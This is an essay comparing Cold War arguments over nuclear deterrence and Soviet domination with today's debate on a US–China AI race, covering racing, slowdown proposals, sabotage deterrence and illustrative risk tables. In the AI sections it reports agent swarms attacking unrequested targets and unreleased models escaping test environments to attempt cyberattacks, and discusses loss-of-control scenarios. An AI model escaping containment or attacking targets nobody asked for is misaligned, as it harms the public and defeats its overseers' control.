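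A Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officers in the early 1990s, and Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the resulting study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. According to the officers, a 1968 defense ministry study concluded that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. In a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had to press a button, he trembled and asked his defense minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The contractor concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly deterrence restrained Moscow.

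Retired officers of a defeated power have reasons to remember themselves as peaceful, but these men also admitted that their side had sought missile superiority and long kept the option of pre-emption. Those admissions make the rest of their testimony easier to believe.

Sergey Radchenko's *To Run the World*, a history based on recently released Soviet documents, presents Stalin as a leader who dreaded war but took whatever he could get without one. According to the Irish Times (2024), Radchenko finds that Stalin improvised from case to case without a general plan, but always had the expansion of Soviet territory and influence in mind. Radchenko thinks Soviet leaders craved security and recognition. A reviewer in *The Soviet Search for Recognition as a Superpower* (Texas National Security Review) objects that his focus on personalities leaves too little room for ideology. John Lewis Gaddis,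 a leading American historian of the Cold War, argues that the new documents support the traditional view, which blames Soviet expansion for the conflict. According to an essay from the History Cooperative, however, most scholars have found the opposite in one case study after another.

The two views are closer than they sound. A ruler who feels safe only when his neighbors obey him will expand for defensive reasons, and his neighbors lose their freedom whatever his motive. Whether resistance made him stop matters more for the policy debate than why he expanded.

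Korea is the best test. In September 1949 the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to attack. Secretary of State Dean Acheson then publicly left South Korea outside the area the United States would defend, and on 30 January 1950 Stalin said he was willing to help. Lunak thinks Stalin probably misjudged how the Americans would react, while Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, which freed the Chinese to help. On either account, Stalin approved an invasion when the risk to the Soviet Union looked low. Once American troops had intervened in Korea, he had good reason to expect them to fight for Europe too.

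The Berlin crises offer similar evidence. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, one of them drafted an indictment in case he resisted. The indictment accused him of threatening war over Berlin although nobody in the Soviet Union was foolish enough to "think it necessary to fight" for it. The drafter wanted to discredit Khrushchev, but he evidently expected other Soviet leaders to agree that the threat had been absurd.

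### Mellowing or break-up

Kennan (1947), in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, predicted that if the West contained Soviet power for ten to fifteen years, frustration abroad would increase the strains inside the Soviet system until it either mellowed or broke up. American Foreign Relations' *Containment* explains that this policy promised an eventual American victory and the liberation of Eastern Europe without a preventive war.

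Others thought totalitarian governments could not change in this way. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski judged in 1956 that a successful revolution against one was unlikely. As late as 1979, Jeane Kirkpatrick, later the American ambassador to the United Nations, wrote that the century's history gave no reason to expect such governments to transform themselves. If she was right, Soviet rule over Western Europe might have lasted as long as the Soviet state did.

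Soviet rule began to mellow within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953. More than 1.6 million prisoners had died in his labor camps, the Gulag, according to incomplete data in *Soviet Gulag*, by the Platform of European Memory and Conscience. The true number is higher because camp officials recorded some dead prisoners as escaped, a practice the historian Mikhail Nakonechnyi found in the papers of a Siberian camp. Stalin's successors bloodily suppressed mutinies in the camps but released more than half of the prisoners. The last camp for political prisoners closed in 1987.

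The new leaders did not extend this tolerance to countries that tried to leave. In November 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary after its government announced it was withdrawing from the Warsaw Pact. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled. In August 1968 Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop reforms that the country's own Communist Party had started. Those reforms already counted against Kirkpatrick's view, because they showed that a communist government could reform itself if Moscow let it.

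Poland followed a similar course more slowly. About 10 million Poles joined the independent trade union Solidarity in 1980 and 1981. The Polish government then imposed martial law and banned it. Solidarity survived underground, and in the partly free elections of June 1989 it won 99 of the 100 seats in the upper house. This gives some support to King-Hall's belief that unarmed people could wear down an occupier. But the same methods had failed in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the main difference in 1989 was that Gorbachev had decided not to send troops.

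By the end of 1989 communist governments had lost their monopoly of power in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. Few people died in the process except in Romania, where about a thousand did. The Soviet Union broke up two years later. Kennan was right about the direction of events and at least partly right about the cause, but containment took about three times as long as he had asked readers to suppose.

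### Degrees of domination

The Soviet Union dominated nearby countries in very different ways. The figures for output per person are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences.

| Country | Form of domination | Years | Examples of repression | Output per person, 1950 and 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Restricted foreign policy | 1948–1991 | Self-censorship about the Soviet Union | $4,300 and $16,900 |
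| Czechoslovakia | Satellite government | 1948–1989 | About 250 political executions; more than 100 dead in the 1968 invasion | $3,500 and $8,500 |
| Hungary | Satellite government | 1949–1989 | The dead of 1956, and more than 200 executions afterwards | $2,500 and $6,500 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Annexation | 1940–41 and 1944–1991 | About 90,000 people deported in March 1949 alone | No comparable figure |

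Finland had fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, and lost about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence. In a 1948 treaty it promised to resist any German attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. It turned down Marshall Plan aid and stayed out of NATO. Soviet pressure helped bring down a coalition government in the winter of 1958. In 1961 the Soviet Union demanded military consultations, and the main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen withdrew from the coming election. Kekkonen stayed in office for a quarter of a century. Still, Finns voted in free elections, owned their own businesses, and became as rich as Austrians.

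The satellite states suffered more. Czechoslovakia was almost as rich as neighboring Austria in 1950 but only half as rich by 1990. People in the satellite states could not choose their governments or, for the most part, leave. Yet after the early 1950s, governments in Eastern Europe killed comparatively few people. The full American war plan of 1961 would have killed more than 2.6 million Poles, far more than communist rule killed in Poland in 44 years. Soviet planners showed no more concern for Polish lives. The Washington Times (2006) reports that their plans for a nuclear war in Europe would have prompted NATO strikes on Warsaw and 40 other Polish cities and towns.

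The appropriate comparison for the worst fears of Soviet domination is Stalin's rule over the Soviet Union itself. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Gulag Accounts* cites the British historian R. W. Davies, who concluded from the archives that the communists directly or indirectly killed 10 to 11 million people there in the 1930s. The deaths amounted to about 6.5 percent of a population of roughly 160 million, and the famine of 1933 was the largest single cause. The same death rate among 300 million Western Europeans would have meant about 20 million dead.

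In the 1958 estimate that Russell cited against Hook, a nuclear war would kill everyone in Western Europe and 360 million Americans and Russians, about 660 million people in all, or 33 times as many. In 1949 the comparison would have been much closer. The Joint Chiefs' committee expected atomic bombing to kill at most 2.7 million people in the Soviet Union, though the long ground war that followed might have killed many times that number. So between 1949 and 1961, nuclear war became much deadlier and Soviet rule much milder, and Russell gave these two changes as his reasons for changing his mind.

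The record of communist rule also includes China, where the famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people between 1959 and 1961. A forecast for a communist world has to include the chance of another Stalin or Mao, as well as another Brezhnev.

### Whether the West could have yielded and waited

Eastern Europe survived Soviet rule and then recovered its freedom. But the Soviet system broke up while a rich and well-armed West was resisting it, and that resistance probably contributed to the breakup. Eastern Europe's recovery therefore does not show that Western Europe, or even the whole West, could have yielded in 1958 and been free again by 1989.

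East Germans could watch West German television. Several million of them left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Hungarians and Poles heard uncensored news from Western radio stations, and their governments borrowed heavily from Western banks. According to Lunak, Soviet generals worried in the 1980s that they were falling behind in high-precision conventional weapons. Hook argued that a worldwide tyranny would face no outside power. If the West had surrendered, Soviet citizens would have had no freer and richer society to compare with their own, and the generals would have had no rival to keep up with.

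The release of the Gulag prisoners supports Russell better than the events of 1989 do, because foreigners had much less to do with it. Stalin's successors feared one another and did not want to live under another Stalin. The camps were also expensive, and the mutinies showed that they were becoming hard to control. These pressures could arise inside a world government too, so it might stop killing its subjects in large numbers after a tyrant's death, though it might never give up power.

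Soviet moderation abroad may also have depended on Western strength. Finland's terms were mild partly because the Finns had shown that conquering them would mean heavy losses, and partly because harsher treatment might have driven neutral Sweden into NATO, a reason that would not have existed without the alliance. Lunak similarly argues that Stalin did not plan to repeat the Korean war in Europe but might have behaved differently without NATO. Stalin's caution in the late 1940s is not evidence against this, because he did not know how few American bombs were ready for use and his country was exhausted by war.

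The fall of the six satellite governments should also count as roughly one example of an empire ending, not six of a tyranny ending, because they fell together when all six depended on Soviet troops. If each had a separate 10 percent chance of falling in a given year, the chance of all six falling in the same year would be one in a million. Under world rule, reformers in any one country would likewise have to wait for a change at the center, and if the center never changed, nobody would be free.

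Two other communist states are less reassuring precedents. North Korea has lasted since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union did, under three generations of the Kim family. It has survived even though South Korea, across the border, is free and far richer. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of the population in less than four years. They had not moderated by 1979, when the Vietnamese army drove them from power. Under a single world government, there would be no outside army to intervene.

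### What resistance cost

Much of the fighting in the Cold War took place in *proxy wars*, in which the superpowers backed opposing sides and avoided openly fighting each other. Estimates of how many people died vary widely.

| War | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–1953 | 2.5 to 3 million |
| Vietnam, 1955–1975 | 1 to 3 million |
| Afghanistan, 1979–1989 | About 1 million |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | 500,000 or more |

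Not all of these deaths resulted from Western resistance. Stalin approved the first of these wars, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and all four also had local causes. But most of the victims were people in poor countries who had little say in the Cold War, and they rarely appeared in Western discussions of what freedom was worth.

The wars in Korea and Vietnam had opposite results. In Korea, the United States kept the South from coming under communist rule, with terrible loss of life. South Korea was a dictatorship for most of the next 35 years but then became a prosperous democracy, while the North is still a police state. A defender of the war can reasonably say that it spared tens of millions of people the domination that continues in the North.

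The United States lost in Vietnam. The communists sent large numbers of southerners to camps, and hundreds of thousands of people fled by sea. Laos and Cambodia also came under communist rule. Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not, although American officials had warned that they might. In 1986 the Vietnamese government began to allow private business. On that evidence, much of the killing only delayed the communist victory. Some supporters of the war reply that the delay gave Vietnam's neighbors time to grow stronger, but this is hard to test.

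Nuclear deterrence was expensive as well. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings Institution study, estimated that the United States had spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on nuclear weapons since 1940. Containment also carried a risk of nuclear war, as the period's near misses show. If that risk was 4 percent over 44 years, the low end of the range, and a war would have killed 360 million people outright, the expected toll was about 14 million. That is more than the combined toll of the four proxy wars, though the comparison should include only the risk that firmness added.

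### Premises that failed and premises nobody tested

The hawks' most important mistake was to think that a general war with the Soviet Union was inevitable, a belief on which the case for preventive war depended. Some hawks also wrongly believed that communist governments could never reform, which made Soviet rule look permanent in countries where it lasted about forty years.

Their opponents made a similar mistake about deterrence. The Quakers and Jaspers expected it to fail, but it outlasted the Soviet Union. Some of this may have been luck, but a person who chose surrender in 1958, believing that nuclear war was otherwise nearly certain, would have given up his freedom because of a false forecast. The Soviet Union also held on to satellites that could not have endangered its territory, and its troops invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia to keep control of them.

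The unilateralists who wanted only Britain to give up its bomb have a stronger case in hindsight, since nothing in the Soviet archives suggests that the British bomb prevented an invasion.

The West never disarmed completely, so nobody knows how the Soviet leaders would have treated it if it had. Their war plans assumed a strong enemy, and their caution may have reflected that enemy's strength. No government has ever ruled the whole world either, so the Soviet collapse does not show how long worldwide communist rule, the case Russell and Hook disagreed about, would have lasted.

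## How the AI debate uses the Cold War precedent

In the AI debate, China takes the place of the Soviet Union. The catastrophe is a loss of human control over AI, which could range from a swarm of programs crippling the internet to human extinction. Domination would mean China getting far enough ahead in AI to impose its will on other countries. Both people who want the United States to stay ahead and people who want it to slow down or negotiate cite the Cold War. Most of them repeat arguments from the debate over nuclear weapons.

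### Keeping the lead

In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher published a long essay that became the best-known case for racing. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a year or two might then let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces. A dictator with such a lead could use obedient robot police and soldiers to make his rule permanent. The researcher thought a treaty would be too easy to break, so he wanted democracies to get ahead and then impose safety rules on everyone else.

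The fear of permanent rule repeats Hook's objection to Russell, except that robots take the place of a nuclear monopoly. The plan for imposing rules is closer to Russell's position in the late 1940s, when he hoped that American superiority would lead to international control. But the 2024 essay also argued that a lead would help safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems, which a country two months ahead could not do.

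Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes Bessent's earlier remark to a journalist that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over". Like "better dead than red", these statements rank the outcomes but don't include their probabilities. Bessent's position is more moderate than they suggest. He criticized "alarmism" in October but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

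In *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, Laffin (2026) argued that regulation needs a shared morality that Americans no longer have. He thought the realistic course was to beat China and "pray that catastrophes are small". Kahn also insisted that disasters come in different sizes, but he wanted the government to spend money on making them smaller.

### Slowing down by the size of the lead

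In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a middle course. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

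His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors and asked governments to require them to take it too. This resembles Osgood's plan for small unilateral concessions, except that the rivals here are companies.

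*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Amodei argued that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. American companies could therefore slow down only by the amount of their lead over China.

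Slowing down within that limit would reduce the risk of catastrophe without letting China get ahead, but if the United States slowed down further, it would be trading a lower risk of catastrophe for a higher risk that China gets ahead. Dennis Wrong suspected in 1962 that the West had reached the same kind of limit and could no longer reduce the risk of war without accepting more risk of communist expansion.

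Nobody knows exactly how large the American lead over China is. Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos, its model for finding weaknesses in software, within six to eighteen months. A year's delay would leave the United States six months ahead if the lead is eighteen months, but six months behind if the lead is only six. American intelligence agencies made much larger errors about Soviet missiles, even with spy planes and satellites.

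Amodei wants to enlarge the lead as well as draw on it. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using such chips in data centers abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. American policy in 1954 also combined building up strength with negotiating from it, and the superpowers set up their own hotline in 1963.

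### The reply from Beijing and from American critics

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. The state newspaper *Global Times* quoted three Chinese researchers. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, said Amodei was trying to hold China back and widen the American lead while admitting he would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that give their models away.

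Soviet leaders responded similarly to the Baruch Plan, and even Einstein noticed that its terms favored the United States. The Chinese complaint has some merit for the same reason, since China would have to accept limits while the chip controls kept it behind. But rivals can sign a useful agreement while still competing, as the superpowers did when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The commerce ministry also treated an executive's personal essay as American policy.

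Some American critics agree with Beijing about the tone. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) urged the two governments to make AI safety a shared priority instead of racing for dominance. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that supports limits on AI. He argues, as Kennedy did for arms control, that enemies can have a common interest in avoiding disaster.

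Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in. One country might have the best model while the other had more robots, factories or trained engineers, and a small advantage might disappear with the next release. To matter in a war, a lead would have to let one side do something the other could not counter. He also cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China. Critics of the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist, could have asked similar questions.

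Bauschard also argues that the September essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would remain a weapon under the Chinese state's control. This objection is weaker, because the passage he quotes says that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems and would be dangerous even if they did not. A sensible calculation has to include both possibilities.

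His best argument is that racing could start the conflict it is supposed to prevent. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the United States gained a lasting advantage. The National Security Council's planners gave a similar warning in 1954 about provoking the Soviet Union.

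### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) tries to turn that fear into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected that any government that saw a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the attempt. The government might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. Because each side could do this to the other, neither could expect to win by racing. They called this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They opposed a secret American crash program because they thought China would notice it and respond.

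"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes a threat to attack a rival that has not attacked anyone but may soon be too strong to resist. That is a threat of preventive war, though the war could begin with a cyberattack and kill nobody. It differs from nuclear deterrence, which the paper's term "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" recalls, because deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack. Russell's ultimatum had the same form as the paper's threat, and some of the same objections apply. The rival has to believe the threat, and the government making it has to be ready to carry it out.

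To know when to act, a government would also have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's training run was about to produce superintelligence or just a better commercial product. This is harder than detecting a nuclear explosion. General Anderson faced the same problem when he called the building of a hostile force an overt act of war, a standard by which almost any large data center could justify an attack.

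This kind of deterrence could still work even if no one settles the exact threshold. If both governments believe a sprint would probably bring sabotage, both have a reason to move slowly and let the other see what they are doing. But sabotage is much less frightening than the loss of a city, so a government might accept some of it and keep going.

### Ferguson and the atomic monopoly

Ferguson, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, compares the American lead in AI with the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In June 2026 he wrote that for at least six months the United States would have models such as Mythos and China would not. Anthropic had called for locking in a lead of twelve to twenty-four months, and said stricter controls could give America about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

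Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American attack before China had caught up, and might decide to act first. The obvious target is Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over them. Ferguson calls this pre-emption, but it would be closer to preventive war if China acted because it expected to be weaker later, and not because an attack was coming.

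He proposes moving quickly to détente, the relaxation of tension that the superpowers reached in the 1970s. The American companies would agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and the two governments would negotiate arms control for AI and keep the most dangerous models from spreading to other countries. His position is closer to Kennan's than to the hawks', because Kennan also worried about leaving a rival no way out and later favored deep cuts to both sides' nuclear arsenals.

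Ferguson concedes that Soviet leaders would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up. He expects China to behave differently because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it rejected the Baruch Plan. The 1963 test ban is a better precedent for his argument, since the Soviet Union signed it while the United States had far more missiles. But the test ban required much less of Moscow than the Baruch Plan, because the Soviet Union did not have to allow inspectors on its territory or give up any weapons.

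The history of the American nuclear monopoly also gives only limited support to Ferguson's fear of a Chinese first move. Stalin was cautious while he lacked the bomb, and he approved the invasion of South Korea only when he thought the Americans would stay out. This suggests that China would be most likely to move against Taiwan if it doubted the United States would fight. Ferguson does think the war with Iran has weakened American deterrence by using up munitions.

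### Treaties and the nuclear freeze

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Ferguson wants to imitate, has a mixed record. It failed to stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, but far fewer countries have them than Russell expected, and the treaty may be part of the reason. Whether a similar record would be good enough for AI depends on how much harm each failure could do. The nine nuclear powers have so far avoided a nuclear war, but if a single uncontrolled AI project could cause a global catastrophe, a treaty that stopped most projects would not be enough.

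Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, reports that campaigners who want to halt AI development are copying the nuclear freeze movement of the late 1970s and 1980s. He disapproves, and recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

Supporters of the freeze wanted both superpowers, not just the United States, to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Critics objected that this would leave new Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe with no American equivalent. The United States began deploying its own missiles there in 1983, and in 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy that whole class of weapon. Opponents of the freeze credit the deployment for this agreement, though supporters can reply that the protests gave President Ronald Reagan a reason to negotiate.

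That objection does not carry over easily to AI, because a verified freeze today would preserve an American advantage, and China would have more reason to complain. Verifying the freeze is the harder problem. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) holds that if the United States is considering a slower pace, it must get serious about ensuring that China restrains itself too.

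### Compton's three in a million

People who want a fixed limit on the risk from AI sometimes cite a decision from before the Cold War. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, suggested that an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the sea and end all life. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. In his 1956 memoir, Compton recalled concluding that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

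In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million. She wrote that the calculations put the chance slightly lower.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Compton's memoir gives no such figure. He wrote there that the bomb must not be built unless the physicists firmly concluded that it could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later insisted that the reaction was impossible, not merely improbable. A 1946 Los Alamos report compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose, and found that the losses were always greater. Such a calculation produces a safety margin, which Compton or Buck may have turned into odds.

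The three-in-a-million figure is still useful as a statement of values. Suppose that giving up the bomb would have raised the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points. Someone who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of extinction to prevent that increase thinks extinction is about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. Russell also ranked extinction as the worse outcome in 1958, but he didn't put a number on it, and he was comparing it with rule by Khrushchev's regime, which was far less bad than the Nazis'.

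The three-in-a-million figure is much less useful as a safety standard, because nobody can measure so small a risk. The designers of the 15-megaton test of 1954 expected about 6 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The chance of such a mistake is usually far greater than three in a million.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of superintelligence, before building it. He put his own estimate above 90 percent. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build it. That is true, but somebody still has to judge how much risk remains after the precautions. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what level of risk would make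 it stop.

### A race in numbers

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a 2024 post by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, compares the two dangers directly. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The main inputs are the chance of catastrophe under each policy and the value of a future in which the United States or China succeeds. To niplav's surprise, racing came out better on average than not racing. Campaigning for an international project was better still if the campaign had at least a 20 percent chance of success.

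A smaller model with invented numbers shows why racing can win.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of Chinese domination if there is no catastrophe | Overall chance of domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 15% | 20% | 17% |
| Stand aside | 10% | 80% | 72% |

Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of domination by 55, so it is the better policy unless catastrophe is more than 11 times as bad as domination. In Lackey's comparison, a disarmed United States could not be drawn into a two-sided nuclear war, but the United States could stay out of the AI race and still suffer a catastrophe, because China might cause one alone.

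The result changes quickly if racing is more dangerous. The next table keeps everything else the same.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| 12% | 27 |
| 15% | 11 |
| 20% | 5.6 |
| 30% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.6 |

At 10 percent, racing adds no risk of catastrophe, so it is better however bad a catastrophe would be. The choice depends mostly on the difference in risk between the two policies, rather than on how dangerous AI is in general. If the chance of catastrophe were 55 percent with a race and 50 percent without one, the ratio would be about 6, even though both policies would be far more dangerous than in the first table. Someone who is very pessimistic about AI can therefore still favor racing if they think China would build it just as recklessly alone.

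Critics of the race disagree because they think American restraint would make China more careful. If standing aside lowered the chance of catastrophe to 3 percent instead of 10, the ratio would fall from 11 to about 5. Compton's figure implies that extinction is 33,000 times as bad as domination. Someone who shared those values would race only if racing added less than about 17 in a million to the chance of extinction.

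The model can also include an attempt at a joint project. Suppose an agreement with China would cut the chance of catastrophe to 3 percent and the chance of domination without a catastrophe to 5 percent. Suppose too that a failed attempt would delay the United States, so that the chance of domination in a later race would be 40 percent instead of 20. If catastrophe is five times as bad as domination, the attempt is better than racing at once when its chance of success is above 19 percent. If catastrophe is twenty times as bad, a 7 percent chance is enough.

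## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The break-even ratio applies to AI as it did to nuclear weapons. But the Cold War helps estimate the chances of catastrophe and domination only where AI resembles a nuclear arsenal. AI differs from a nuclear arsenal in at least eight ways, and these differences do not all favor the same side of the debate.

### Harm from building and harm from use

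Nuclear weapons did some harm without a war, since tests spread fallout and a few bombers crashed with bombs on board. But the catastrophe people feared required somebody to fire the weapons. An AI system that its developers cannot control could do harm as soon as they switch it on. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

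Deterrence gives little protection against losing control of AI, because it works by giving a rival government a reason not to attack, and no government decides to lose control. The closest parallel in the Cold War debates is Kahn's Doomsday Machine, which he rejected because nobody could control it. The danger of losing control supports the case for restraint, but only if the restraint is mutual, since China could still cause a catastrophe on its own.

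AI also has peaceful uses, which missiles lacked. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a delay would mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 20 million more deaths, or 0.25 percent of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Supporters of racing therefore have a stronger objection to an open-ended pause than opponents of the nuclear freeze had.

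### Winning without control

The United States won the race for the atomic bomb in 1945 and could control the weapon it had built, whereas the first country to build superintelligence might be the first to be harmed by it. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the present situation a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. It concludes that the rational move is to ignore the risk, because everyone shares the risk but only the winner gets the prize.

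A government can disregard the risk its rival would create anyway, but not the risk it adds itself. It also gains from finishing first only if it keeps control of what it builds. Suppose a careful American effort has a 50 percent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of keeping control. Rushing raises the chance of finishing first to 80 percent but lowers the chance of then keeping control to 60 percent. China rushes whatever the Americans do, and also has a 60 percent chance of keeping control if it finishes first.

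| American policy | United States first and in control | Catastrophe | Chinese domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful effort | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Rushed effort | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Stand aside | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Compared with a careful effort, rushing makes the United States much more likely to finish first but hardly more likely to end up with an AI it controls. Rushing raises the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points and lowers the chance of domination by 18, so it is the better choice only if catastrophe is less than 1.2 times as bad as domination. Standing aside makes both outcomes more likely than a careful effort does.

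The result depends on how much haste reduces the chance of staying in control. If a rushed effort stayed in control 80 percent of the time, it would do better than the careful one on both dangers. The figures are invented, but they show why finishing first is a poor measure of success. Bauschard similarly asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

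### Whether a rival can catch up

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies at Los Alamos. A nuclear lead also lost much of its value once the follower had a few hundred warheads, which were enough to devastate the leader. AI might be different if it helps to build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI could do most of the research while people set its direction, or AI systems could design their own successors at a pace set largely by the supply of computing power.

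Anthropic's evidence for the third is suggestive but limited. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what to do next. A separate model rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model better than the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

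Faster progress can make a lead of the same length more valuable. Gordon Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the length of task its models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country six months ahead has models that can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's models can. If the doubling time fell to one month, they could complete tasks 64 times as long.

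Even then the rival would reach the same level six months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to stop the rival through sabotage, war or control of the chip supply. The United States had an atomic monopoly for four years but did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, partly because the American arsenal was so weak.

If a lead could become permanent, second place would be much more dangerous than it was in 1949. That supports the American case for racing, but it gives China the same reason to race. Salib and his co-author expect China to reject any deal that would keep it in second place forever.

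### Caplan and permanent tyranny

In January 2026 Amodei listed "a global totalitarian dictatorship" among the dangers of AI, alongside AI that overpowers humanity (The Irish Times, 2026). The economist Bryan Caplan had examined this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), where he asked why totalitarian governments had not lasted and found two main weaknesses. One was succession, since the leaders who took over after Stalin and Mao died gave up much of the terror. The other was the outside world, since other countries could defeat a totalitarian state in war, or its rulers and subjects could see that people lived better elsewhere.

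Caplan thought new technology could remove the first weakness. Longer lives would postpone succession, and better surveillance and personality tests would help a ruler pick loyal heirs and officials. A world government would remove the second weakness. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

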